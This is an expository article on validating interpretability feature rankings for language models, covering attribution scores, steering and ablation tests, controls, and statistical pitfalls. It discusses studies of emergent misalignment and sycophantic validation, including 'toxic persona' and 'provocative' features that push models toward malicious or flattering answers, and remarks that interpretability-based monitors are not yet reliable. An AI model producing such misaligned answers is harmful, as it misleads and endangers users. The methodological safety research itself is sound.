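# Validating interpretability feature attributions when only a few model behaviours can be tested

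## How features are ranked, and what validating a ranking means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Much of this work on large language models involves making ranked lists. Researchers split the model's internal state into a very large number of parts, estimate how much each part contributed to some behaviour (such as flattery or false health advice), and sort the parts by that estimate. They then use the top of the list to explain the behaviour, monitor the model while it runs, or change the behaviour. Validating the ranking means checking by experiment that the parts near the top affect the behaviour more than the others do, including on cases that weren't used to make the list. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs monitors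 built on interpretability tools, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Activations, features and interventions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After every layer, the model's state at a given token is a vector of, typically, several thousand numbers. These numbers are the activations. Single entries of the vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that learns to rewrite the vector in more readable units:

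a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here a is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE learned, and each z is the amount of that direction present at the token. The SAE is trained to reconstruct a accurately while keeping almost all the z's at zero, which is why it is called "sparse". A feature, which many papers call a "latent", is one of these directions together with its activation z. The number of features m can be far larger than the number of entries in a, and is about 2 million in the OpenAI work described below.

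Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and listing the vocabulary tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The label is a guess about what the feature responds to. To find out how the feature affects the output, researchers have to intervene on it, by steering or ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation a, giving a + s·d, where s is the steering strength. A negative s pushes the model the other way. Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Zero ablation subtracts z·d, while mean ablation sets the feature to its average value over many prompts, which disturbs the model less when the feature is nearly always a little active.

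To measure a feature's effect by steering, researchers have to sample new completions from the steered model and grade them. Doing this for every feature is impractical. One OpenAI study had 2.1 million features and 44 test prompts, so even one completion per prompt at a single steering strength would require about 92 million completions. Researchers therefore rank all the features with a method that takes much less compute, then run steering experiments on the highest-ranked ones.

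### Ranking by activation

An obvious score that takes little compute is how much more active a feature is when the behaviour occurs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a version of it to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad car-maintenance advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran the model on 44 evaluation prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They tested the top 1,000 by steering with each at the same fixed strength. For the features that did best, they then tuned the strength individually, keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%, and ended with the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they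 named "toxic persona", pushed the original model toward misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues' activation ordering worked as a coarse filter but was a poor ranking of causes. They number each feature by its original place in that ordering. The toxic persona feature was 10th, and the other nine finalists were 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A cut at the top 100 would have kept four of the ten. Nobody steered with the features beyond 1,000th place, so their effects are unknown.

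Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason to expect this. Scores of this kind come from observing the model on natural prompts, while steering and ablation change the activations in ways that those prompts may not produce. Two models can give the same outputs on every activation the prompts produce, yet respond differently to a push along a direction in which those activations don't vary. Every observational score is then identical for the two models, even though steering along that direction affects them differently. Their own evaluation was open to this problem. Each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, whose activations can differ along at most ten independent directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of those directions.

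Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they chose this example after running their main analyses, so it serves only as an illustration.

### The attribution score

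Attribution estimates how much the output would have changed without a feature, instead of measuring how active the feature was, and does so without removing the feature. The running example from here on is an OpenAI study, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which uses the version of attribution below.

Take a prompt and a completion C that shows the behaviour. Let L be the log-loss of the completion, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to C, so that a higher L means a less likely completion. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt in a middle layer, ā the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts, and d the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The dot product a·d says how far the activation extends along the feature. Mean ablation changes that amount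 to ā·d and leaves everything else in the activation alone. The exact effect is

ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(as it was)

and a positive ΔL means that the feature had been making the completion more likely. Computing it takes a separate run of the model for each feature. But for a small enough step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its slope times the length of the step (a first-order Taylor expansion). Write g for the gradient of L with respect to the activation. The slope along the feature is then g·d, the step is (ā − a)·d, and so

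ΔL ≈ (g·d) × ((ā − a)·d) = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The right-hand side is the attribution score. Suppose the slope g·d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average along the feature. The score is then 0.6, which predicts that setting the feature to its average would multiply the completion's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

This saves compute because g does not depend on the feature. One backward pass gives g, and each of the 2 million scores then needs only two dot products. The general technique is called attribution patching. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), it takes two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all of a model's components on a given pair of prompts.

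A feature's score depends on both its slope and how far it is from its average value. A feature with a steep slope could change the completion a great deal if someone changed its value, but if it sits at its average on this prompt, its score is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this to distinguish features that could cause a completion from features that did. For the same reason, they prefer completions sampled from the model to text that someone else wrote.

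A raw score also reflects much that is unrelated to the behaviour. For example, features for medical vocabulary support any answer to a medical question, good or bad. So the two researchers sample a second completion C′ from the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract its score. Both completions share the same activations at the prompt tokens, so only the gradients differ. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to attributing the log of the ratio between the two completions' probabilities, which better isolates the behaviour. They then average over the prompt tokens and over many pairs.

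The formula simplifies by using the projection a·d and ignoring the SAE's encoder, which computes z. This affects what the ranking measures. Two million directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so a·d can be well above average at a token where the feature is off in the SAE, because a feature with a similar direction is on. Guo and colleagues instead build their ablations from the encoder's activation, so two studies that both report "attribution" can order the same features differently.

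### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from a·d to ā·d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point to the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, as a case where this assumption fails. At an input of 6, the standard sigmoid is at 0.998 and almost flat. Extrapolating from the slope there gives a drop of about 0.015 when the input moves back to 0, but the true drop is about 0.5, more than thirty times as much. A feature that has pushed the output onto the plateau therefore looks unimportant despite its large effect.

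In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the main error in real networks to the layers downstream of the component under study. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They compared attribution with exact patching (swapping in the activation from a contrasting prompt and rerunning the model) on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the 7th-largest true effect on a name-completion task but ranked only 27th by attribution, so a list of the top 20 would have omitted it.

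Estimated effects can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a correlation of only R² = 0.27 between estimated and exact effects for the connections between components, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects.

Averaging over many prompts reduces these errors less than one might hope. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the method tends to misjudge the same components in the same direction across prompts. Because the errors are consistent, corrections can be learned from a few exactly measured prompts. On a factual-completion task, these corrections cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%.

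Most of these measurements concern attention heads and neurons, and SAE features may be an easier case. Editing one feature is often a smaller change than replacing a head's whole output, and the error of a first-order estimate grows roughly with the square of the change. Guo and colleagues tested single-feature ablations in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where an ablation had any effect, the gradient estimate got its sign right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe that regressed the output on the feature's activation. This is good evidence for using attribution rather than activation to choose what to test. But attribution scores are meant to rank features by the size of their effects, and getting the sign right doesn't show that the ranking is right, so intervention experiments are still just as necessary.

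### The running example

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two behaviours. For emergent misalignment, they used a model that had become more broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of its completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned response to the same prompt. For undesirable validation, where a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it should not, they collected 148 pairs from another model in the same way. In each case they computed the attribution difference within pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest values.

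The researchers then steered the misaligned model away from each of the 100 features, to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and steered a separate, well-behaved model toward each, to see whether it appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions against a rubric. They compared the results with two baselines. The first is the top 100 features by difference in activation between the misaligned and the well-behaved model, which is essentially the earlier approach of Wang and colleagues. The second is the typical range of effects from steering with random features. Any sufficiently hard push on a model's activations changes its output somehow, so an effect within that range is weak evidence that the feature matters.

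In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour, in either direction, and its features had a larger effect on average. Many of the features for emergent misalignment were also associated with suggestive words, such as "fraudulent" and "satan".

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies, which surprised the two researchers. It was also the strongest feature on both lists for steering toward the behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its top-activating passages were heated political commentary, its associated words included "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced incendiary text. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

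Two rankings of 2 million candidate features will not agree on first place by luck, but the agreement could have two explanations. Misalignment and excessive validation may share a mechanism, which would be an interesting discovery about the model. Or making a model's prose more provocative may worsen its scores on almost any rubric about appropriate behaviour. In that case, the same feature might rank first for other behaviours too, and we would learn little about any of them from its rank. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say only that the convergence deserves more attention, which seems right. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing more behaviours, preferably including some for which provocative language is irrelevant.

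### Three claims of different size

A study like this can support a claim about prompts, about a behaviour or about a method, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

The narrowest claim is that these features matter on these prompts. The OpenAI experiments test this directly. Changing the features changed the graded behaviour, and changing random features typically had less effect. A small gap remains because the attribution score estimates what mean ablation would do in the misaligned model, while half of the steering tests used a different model. Success in that other model shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it produced the original completions. Steering the misaligned model away from the feature comes closer to showing that.

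The claim that the features matter for emergent misalignment or undesirable validation in general is larger, because it covers prompts that nobody has tried yet. A fresh completion is a new sample from the model, but it may still answer an old prompt, and features that drive the answers to a few dozen questions about money or health might have no effect on others. Each prompt here also had to yield both good and bad completions before it could supply a pair, so the ranking describes borderline cases and leaves out prompts on which the model always misbehaves. The larger claim also implies that the features are specific to the behaviour, which the provocative feature shows can be hard to establish.

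The broadest claim is that attribution finds the right features for behaviours in general, or finds them better than activation differences do. This claim matters most to someone about to use the method on a new problem, but the study tested it on only two behaviours. The 35 and 148 pairs make each comparison steadier, but more pairs about undesirable validation would not increase the number of behaviours tested. The same team also tested both behaviours, using the same set of features and the same rival method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not state the general claim explicitly, but they argue that their result is "not surprising" because attribution estimates causal influence and activation does not. That argument probably supports the general claim more strongly than the two wins do, though the evidence on when gradients mislead limits how far it applies.

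### The searches behind a result

Whichever claim is at stake, the reported result comes from two searches. The first is over features. In the running example, it narrowed 2 million features to 100, and then to the one feature that was named and given its own section. The 53% and 40% are the largest steering effects among the features on both lists, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be somewhat too high. In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues also used the same 44 evaluation prompts first to rank features by activation and then to measure steering. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three related ones were still in the top 100. That is reassuring about the ranking, but they did no such check for the steering results.

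The other search is over configurations. Researchers have to choose the attribution formula, the layer, the rule for averaging over tokens, the list length k and the intervention strength, and most of these have several defensible settings. Three formulas, four layers, two averaging rules, three values of k and four strengths already give 288 defensible configurations. Some choices also rely on human judgement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a 2026 follow-up to the work of Wang and colleagues, takes the top 200 features per domain and then selects among them by hand, giving priority to those whose explanations mention, for example, jailbreaks, toxic content or a mocking tone. This may well be sensible, but it means the list favours the expected answer before any test begins.

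Intervention strength is a choice that is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the measurement. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering one feature at one typical strength tests only one of many conditions. The others include different strengths, steering several features together, and steering along random directions of matched size. In two small models, they studied features whose top passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Under steering, these features switched to producing a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other. An experimenter who had tested only the first condition would have reported the label as confirmed.

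Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the same recipe for both of their behaviours, which leaves less room to tune it to each one. Write-ups in this field seldom record how many other recipes a team tried beforehand.

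## What a ranking should be tested against

To check a ranking, researchers need two numbers for each feature they test. One is the score s used to rank the feature. The other is the effect e, which they get by changing the feature inside the model and measuring how much the behaviour changes. The effect might be the fall in the share of misaligned answers after steering away from the feature, or the rise in log-loss after ablating it. Attribution quality is any measure of how well the scores predict the effects. There are several such measures, and the same ranking can do well on one and badly on another.

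### Measures of attribution quality

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. Sort the n tested features once by score and once by effect, and let dⱼ be the gap between feature j's two positions. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

This is 1 when the two orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

The share of the top k with a real effect, often called precision at k, is

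P(k) = (number of features in the top k with |eⱼ| > τ) / k

where τ is the threshold for calling an effect real. A sensible τ comes from random features, for example the effect that only 5% of them exceed. A worthless list would then score about 0.05.

The last measure keeps the size of the effects:

D(k) = (mean effect of the top k) − (mean effect of matched random features)

"Matched" means that the random features resemble the listed ones in ways that affect the size of the intervention, such as how often and how strongly they are active.

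Suppose researchers test ten features. Steering with three of them reduces the behaviour by 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, while the other seven reduce it by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is noise. Method A ranks the three strong features first, in the right order, and the other seven in reverse order. Method B ranks the fourth, fifth and sixth strongest first, then the three strong features, then the remaining four, with each group in the right order. The rank correlation is 0.32 for A and 0.67 for B, but A is more useful for choosing features to steer with. P(3) is 1 for A and 0 for B, and if matched random features average 0.4 points, D(3) is 19.6 points for A and 0.2 for B. Rank correlation counts every position equally, so when most features have almost no effect, it mostly measures how a method orders the noise.

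Averages can also hide effects, because positive and negative changes cancel. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) intervened on features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured the change in the margin between the correct answer's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) and that of the strongest wrong answer. When they changed features at the question's tokens, the margin moved by only 0.002 on average, but the average absolute change was 0.158, because the increases and decreases were about equal. Noise can only increase absolute values, however, so the 0.158 should be compared with the 0.135 they found for random features.

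An estimate can also have the right sign but be far off in size. In Guo and colleagues' single-feature ablations, the gradient estimate had the right sign about equally often in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, but its correlation with the measured effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and only 0.57 in Gemma.

### Why the effect has to come from an intervention

It would be easier to check a ranking against more observations, such as whether the top features are also more active on new prompts that show the behaviour. But that would only test whether the association is stable, not whether the features affect the behaviour.

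Guo and colleagues turn the point about unexplored directions into a short proof. Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of its activation x, and let x₁ be one of the observed activations. Pick a vector ζ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define a second model

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

At every observed activation the added term is zero, so F and F* give the same outputs. Any correlation, difference in means or fitted probe is therefore the same for both. But an intervention that adds a vector u to the activation changes the output of F* by ζ·u more than that of F. Unless u lies in the span of the observed differences, ζ can be chosen to make this extra change any number. So the observations don't determine the size of the intervention's effect, or even its sign.

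This limit applies to what observations alone can establish without further assumptions about the model. Anyone with the model's weights can settle the matter by running the model on the changed activation, or estimate the answer from the gradient.

A toy case from the same paper shows how an observational score can mislead. Two quantities inside a model always take the same value, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first gives a slope of 1, but changing the first alone does not change the output. SAE features that tend to fire together can produce the same error.

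To see how much this matters in real models, the researchers assembled 8,828 prompts from eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features, dropped ten duplicates from the rest, and measured all gradients and interventions on the remaining 1,755. These measurements produced the earlier finding that gradient estimates get the sign of an ablation's effect right far more often than a linear probe does.

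The probe's score of 17% to 35% looks worse than chance, partly because of how the comparison works. The probe used only the activation at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change whenever a feature was off there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features they examined had a non-negligible attribution but a probe prediction of roughly zero, nearly always for this reason. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still disagreed in sign with the gradient estimate for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average. Observational scores in general are therefore weak, but less so than this probe's score suggests.

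Another of their experiments is closer to how people use rankings. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used each of six rules to choose up to ten features, ablated each set as a whole on prompts that the attribution rule had not used, and compared the absolute mean effects. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects in 24 combinations than sets chosen by difference in mean activation, the rule most like the activation baseline in the OpenAI study. They also had larger effects in 23 combinations than sets chosen by a more elaborate observational method that allows for dependence between features, but the average advantage over that method could be due to chance.

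The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their aggregate results, and it favours attribution in one respect. The attribution sets had the largest predicted ablation effect, which is nearly the quantity being tested, while the rival rules selected features by other criteria. That is a fair reason to use attribution when the goal is a large ablation effect, but the same features may not be the best ones for correcting a behaviour.

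A ranking also has to be tested at the strength at which people will intervene, because one that is nearly perfect for small interventions can be close to useless for large ones. Within the same kind of groups, Guo and colleagues counted how often the feature with the highest attribution also had the largest steering response per unit of displacement. It did in all 28 groups when the displacement was one standard deviation of the feature's ordinary variation, in 16 when it was the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 when it was five times that maximum. Picking at random would give about 3. With total response instead of response per unit, the count at the largest displacement is 10.

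### Null, matched and positive controls

Researchers need to compare an intervention's result with the result they would have seen if the feature had nothing to do with the behaviour. Controls make this comparison possible. A null control is a candidate that lacks the claimed property, and a positive control is one that has it. Both go through the same test as the feature.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) begins with a physics example of what can go wrong without null controls. Scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few summary variables, and one standard test is whether those variables predict their own future. A summary that maps every state to zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It passed because a constant is perfectly predictable, and more data would not have revealed the flaw.

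The paper defines three rates. Here, G(c) = 1 if candidate c passes the descriptive test that people ordinarily use to accept candidates, and H(c) = 1 if it passes a separate test of what the claim implies.

- Null acceptance rate: the share of null candidates with G(c) = 1.
- Positive acceptance rate: the share of known genuine candidates with G(c) = 1.
- Consequence agreement rate: among candidates that are not nulls and have G(c) = 1, the share with H(c) = 1.

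The researchers applied this scheme to SAEs they trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They used 60% of the text to train the SAEs, another 20% to match each feature with a token, and the remaining 20% to test the match by ablation. The descriptive test measured enrichment, which is how many times as common a given next token is when the feature fires as in the text overall. A feature passed if this ratio was above 4.

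The null acceptance rate was zero across 16 candidates, which included random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real features. But these nulls were easy to reject because none had an enrichment above 1.2, whereas the features used to make the noisy copies had enrichments between 137 and 187. The researchers admit that rejecting these nulls tests little.

For the ablation test, let ΔL_C be the rise in loss where the feature's token C comes next, and ΔL_other the rise elsewhere. The researchers computed

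S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / (standard error of that difference)

and called a feature supported if S > 1.96 and ΔL_C > 0. Removing the feature therefore has to harm the prediction of its own token, and harm it more than the prediction of other tokens. They took the 150 most enriched features from each of the four layers and could test 405 of the 600. Most of the rest had tokens that were too rare in the final part of the text. For each tested feature they chose three matched controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different top tokens, and measured the effect of ablating them on the original feature's token.

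Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The matched controls rule out the explanation that removing any equally active feature would do the same damage. Enrichment therefore carries information about causal effects, but it is a poor guarantee of them. More than half of the features with strong activation evidence got no support, and counting the untestable ones as failures lowers the supported share from 45% to 31%. The researchers changed the analysis in several ways after a first run, but that run had given similar figures, 46% for enriched features and 7% for controls.

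They also report what amounts to P(k) for the enrichment ranking. The supported share was 0.55 for the top 10 and top 25 features, 0.52 for the top 50, and 0.45 for the top 100 and top 150. Features near the very top were supported somewhat more often, but nearly half of them still failed.

These failures could mean either that the features lack the effect or that the ablation test misses effects that exist. To tell which, the researchers used a positive control, the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the activation. This is the direction in which a small change alters that logit fastest, so removing it should harm the prediction of the token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% of these directions at layer 4 and all of them at layer 8.

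In Pythia-410M the positive control failed at both layers. At layer 8 the test detected only 7% of the directions, and in 93% of cases ablating the direction harmed the target token less than other tokens. The manipulation did not work as intended, so the test's sensitivity in that model is unknown, and a feature that fails may still have a real effect. The results for features that passed are more reliable, because almost none of the matched controls in the same model passed.

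In Pythia-160M alone, where the positive control worked, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. Many of the other 60% probably have no effect that ablation can reveal. But a gradient direction should be about the easiest case to detect, so a test that detects it might still miss a feature with a modest effect.

### Random networks

A null control can also replace the whole model, for example with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of spots examined. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability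 has similar problems, and cite work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still yielded features that looked interpretable.

Their remedy is a significance test. Choose a statistic T that measures how good the explanation is. Then keep the model's architecture, replace its weights with random ones, run the entire interpretability method again and recompute T. After doing this for B random networks,

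p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as in the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is not significant at the 5% level if even one random network does as well as the real one.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on networks with random weights. Presumably random weights still give different words different activations, which is enough for a classifier to pick up on words like "awful". Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random networks only in the middle layers.

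Méloux and colleagues did not test feature rankings, but they do suggest using the correlation between scores and measured effects as a statistic for attribution methods. Comparing that correlation with the one from a random network could be misleading. A first-order estimate works for small changes to any smooth function, so attribution might predict ablation effects as well in a random network as in a trained one. It would then fail the significance test even if it were perfectly accurate. The random network seems better suited to testing claims about content, such as the claim that a feature's top passages share a theme. Even for those claims, Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar. Passing shows only that the result depends on something the model learned, which could be almost anything.

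They list shuffled labels as another possible null, which would take little compute for a ranking like OpenAI's. If researchers swap the labels of the good and the bad completion in a pair, every feature's attribution difference for that pair changes sign. They could shuffle the labels thousands of times and recompute all 2 million averages without running the model again. The highest averages in the shuffled lists would show how large a score chance alone can produce among so many features. Shuffling would not show what the features do, so it can't replace an intervention.

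### Random active features

The most relevant comparison for someone deciding whether a ranking is worth using is with other features of the same model. Drawing these features at random from the whole SAE would make almost any list look good under ablation, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore drew their random features from those active on the test prompts.

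One study examined two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. It looked for features that predicted errors, removed those that mainly tracked things like the answer letter or the prompt template, and kept 55 whose directions strongly influenced the balance between right and wrong answers. It applied the same five interventions to the selected features and to random ones: setting the feature to zero or to its mean, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

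The result depended on where they intervened. At the tokens of the question and the answer options, the selected features moved the margin more than the random ones did, with mean absolute changes of 0.187 and 0.146. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved it less, by 0.154 against 0.237. Testing only the question and the options would have made selection look successful, while testing only the last token would have made it look worse than chance.

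The success is also smaller than it looks. The random features did not exactly match the selected ones in firing frequency or intervention size. When the researchers adjusted for intervention size and other differences, the advantage remained clear only at the answer options. The selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. The 0.189% represents 35 corrections from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, because each pair went through five interventions. The selected features also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones.

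The audit also shows why ranked features should be compared with random features that are active about as often. The researchers adapted a rival method, HalluSAE, and its features moved the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as the random features did. But the typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the typical random feature, and the HalluSAE features did not correct detectably more errors. Nearly all of them also failed the screen for format and content artefacts. Their advantage might have been much smaller against random features that were active on a similar share of prompts.

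If well matched, this control rules out the possibility that any active feature would have had as large an effect. It leaves open whether the effect is specific to the behaviour, which is also the concern with OpenAI's "provocative" feature.

### Features with backups

The usual objection to testing rankings by ablation is that models have redundant parts. Méloux and colleagues describe the "hydra effect", a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that ablating components that had looked causally important sometimes left the behaviour unchanged, because other pathways were enough to produce it.

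Suppose a behaviour appears whenever z₁ + z₂ is at least 1, and both features are at 1. Ablating either one leaves the sum at 1, so the behaviour remains, but ablating both removes it. Single ablations would therefore show an effect of zero for each feature, although together they are entirely responsible for the behaviour. Gradient attribution would also give both features a score of zero, because a small change to either one has no effect. The scores would match the measured effects perfectly, so any measure of attribution quality that compares the two would rate the scores as accurate.

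How often this happens with SAE features is unclear. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also reports switching features on where they are normally silent, which supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had missed. Backups could explain those 100. However, pushing the activation in a direction that favours a token may make the token more likely whether or not the model normally relies on that feature, and the researchers ran no matched controls for this intervention. Guo and colleagues tested interactions directly by ablating whole sets of selected features. Interactions accounted for more than half of the error in the first-order prediction in only one of their four models. This is mildly reassuring, though the test would have missed a backup outside the selected set.

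How much the objection matters depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who plans to remove a feature to stop a behaviour needs to know what happens when it is removed, so if a backup takes over, a measured effect of zero is the right answer. If the claim is instead that the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour, a clear effect under ablation supports it, but the absence of one is weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would require ablating features together with their possible backups, and even 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

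## Counting the independent cases: prompts, behaviours and models

Suppose attribution beats a rival method on 250 prompts, 50 for flattery and 50 for each of four other behaviours. For a claim about flattery in one model, the sample size is 50. For the claim that attribution is the better method in general, it is five, just as OpenAI's many pairs of completions covered only two behaviours. Researchers usually make one ranking per behaviour, so if the flattery ranking happens to put a powerful feature on top, all the flattery prompts will show the benefit. Testing more features doesn't add independent cases either, because a correlation between scores and effects across 100 features is still one result about one behaviour.

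### Pseudoreplication

Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for this error of treating dependent observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats from a population whose true average on some measure is 50. A researcher measures each rat ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the researcher confidently but wrongly concludes that the population average is below 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two numbers and an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. That interval is nearly useless, but it correctly reflects how little two rats can show about the population. Measuring each rat more times would narrow the first interval further without adding any information about other rats.

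Lazic found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

Interpretability data have several such levels. Completions belong to prompts, paraphrases belong to an original prompt, and prompts belong to behaviours. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the completions sampled from them as one unit, because they share the prompt's topic and difficulty. One of its measurements has 195 rows of data but only 75 such units. Even so, the paper counts rows in one comparison, which gives that comparison about two and a half times as many observations as its own rule allows. Grouping by prompt is right for a claim about emergent misalignment, but a claim about behaviours in general would need grouping by behaviour.

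### The design effect

A simple model shows how much information the extra prompts add. Let the result on prompt j of behaviour i be

yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all behaviours, αᵢ is what the prompts of behaviour i have in common, and εᵢⱼ is particular to the prompt. If α has variance A and ε has variance E, the correlation between two prompts of the same behaviour is r = A / (A + E). With B behaviours and m prompts for each, the variance of the overall average is

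A/B + E/(Bm) = (A + E)/(Bm) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor (A + E)/(Bm) is the variance the average would have if all Bm prompts were independent. The other factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average.

With 5 behaviours, 50 prompts each and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 250 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the one that ignores the grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors on popular language-model benchmarks that more than tripled after accounting for related questions.

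More prompts would barely help in this example. With 500 prompts per behaviour instead of 50, the effective sample size rises from 23 to about 25, and it cannot exceed B/r, which is 25 here. Spreading the original 250 prompts over ten behaviours would raise the effective sample size to 43.

Interpretability papers rarely report r, although it matters a great deal. For trials in medical education, where the groups are teaching programmes or clinical sites, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10. For Lazic's two rats, r was 0.83. Estimating r requires several behaviours, because r depends on how much behaviours differ from each other. A researcher with only five behaviours can avoid estimating r by averaging the prompts within each behaviour and analysing the five averages, as in the correct analysis of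 the rats.

### What 2, 5 and 14 behaviours can show

Once each behaviour contributes a single number, there are hard limits on what a small study can establish.

| Behaviours tested | Smallest one-sided sign-test p-value | t multiplier for a 95% interval | Lower 95% bound on the success rate after success on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 12.7 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 2.78 | 0.48 |
| 14 | 0.00006 | 2.16 | 0.77 |

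The sign test counts the behaviours on which one method beats another. If the methods were equally good, each behaviour would be like a coin toss, and the first method would win on all n with probability 0.5ⁿ. Two wins out of two, as in OpenAI's two case studies, would happen by luck one time in four. With five behaviours, a method just reaches the usual 5% level if it wins on all five, but four wins give a p-value of 0.19.

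The t multiplier is used to calculate an interval that extends t × s/√n on either side of the average difference, where s is the standard deviation of the differences across behaviours. Suppose attribution scores 12, 5, 9 and 10 percentage points higher than its rival on four behaviours and 1 point lower on the fifth. The average lead is 7 points and s is 5.1, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 13.4 points. The method is probably better, but its lead on a typical new behaviour could be negligible or nearly twice the reported figure. With two behaviours, the interval extends nine standard deviations on either side, which is too wide to be useful.

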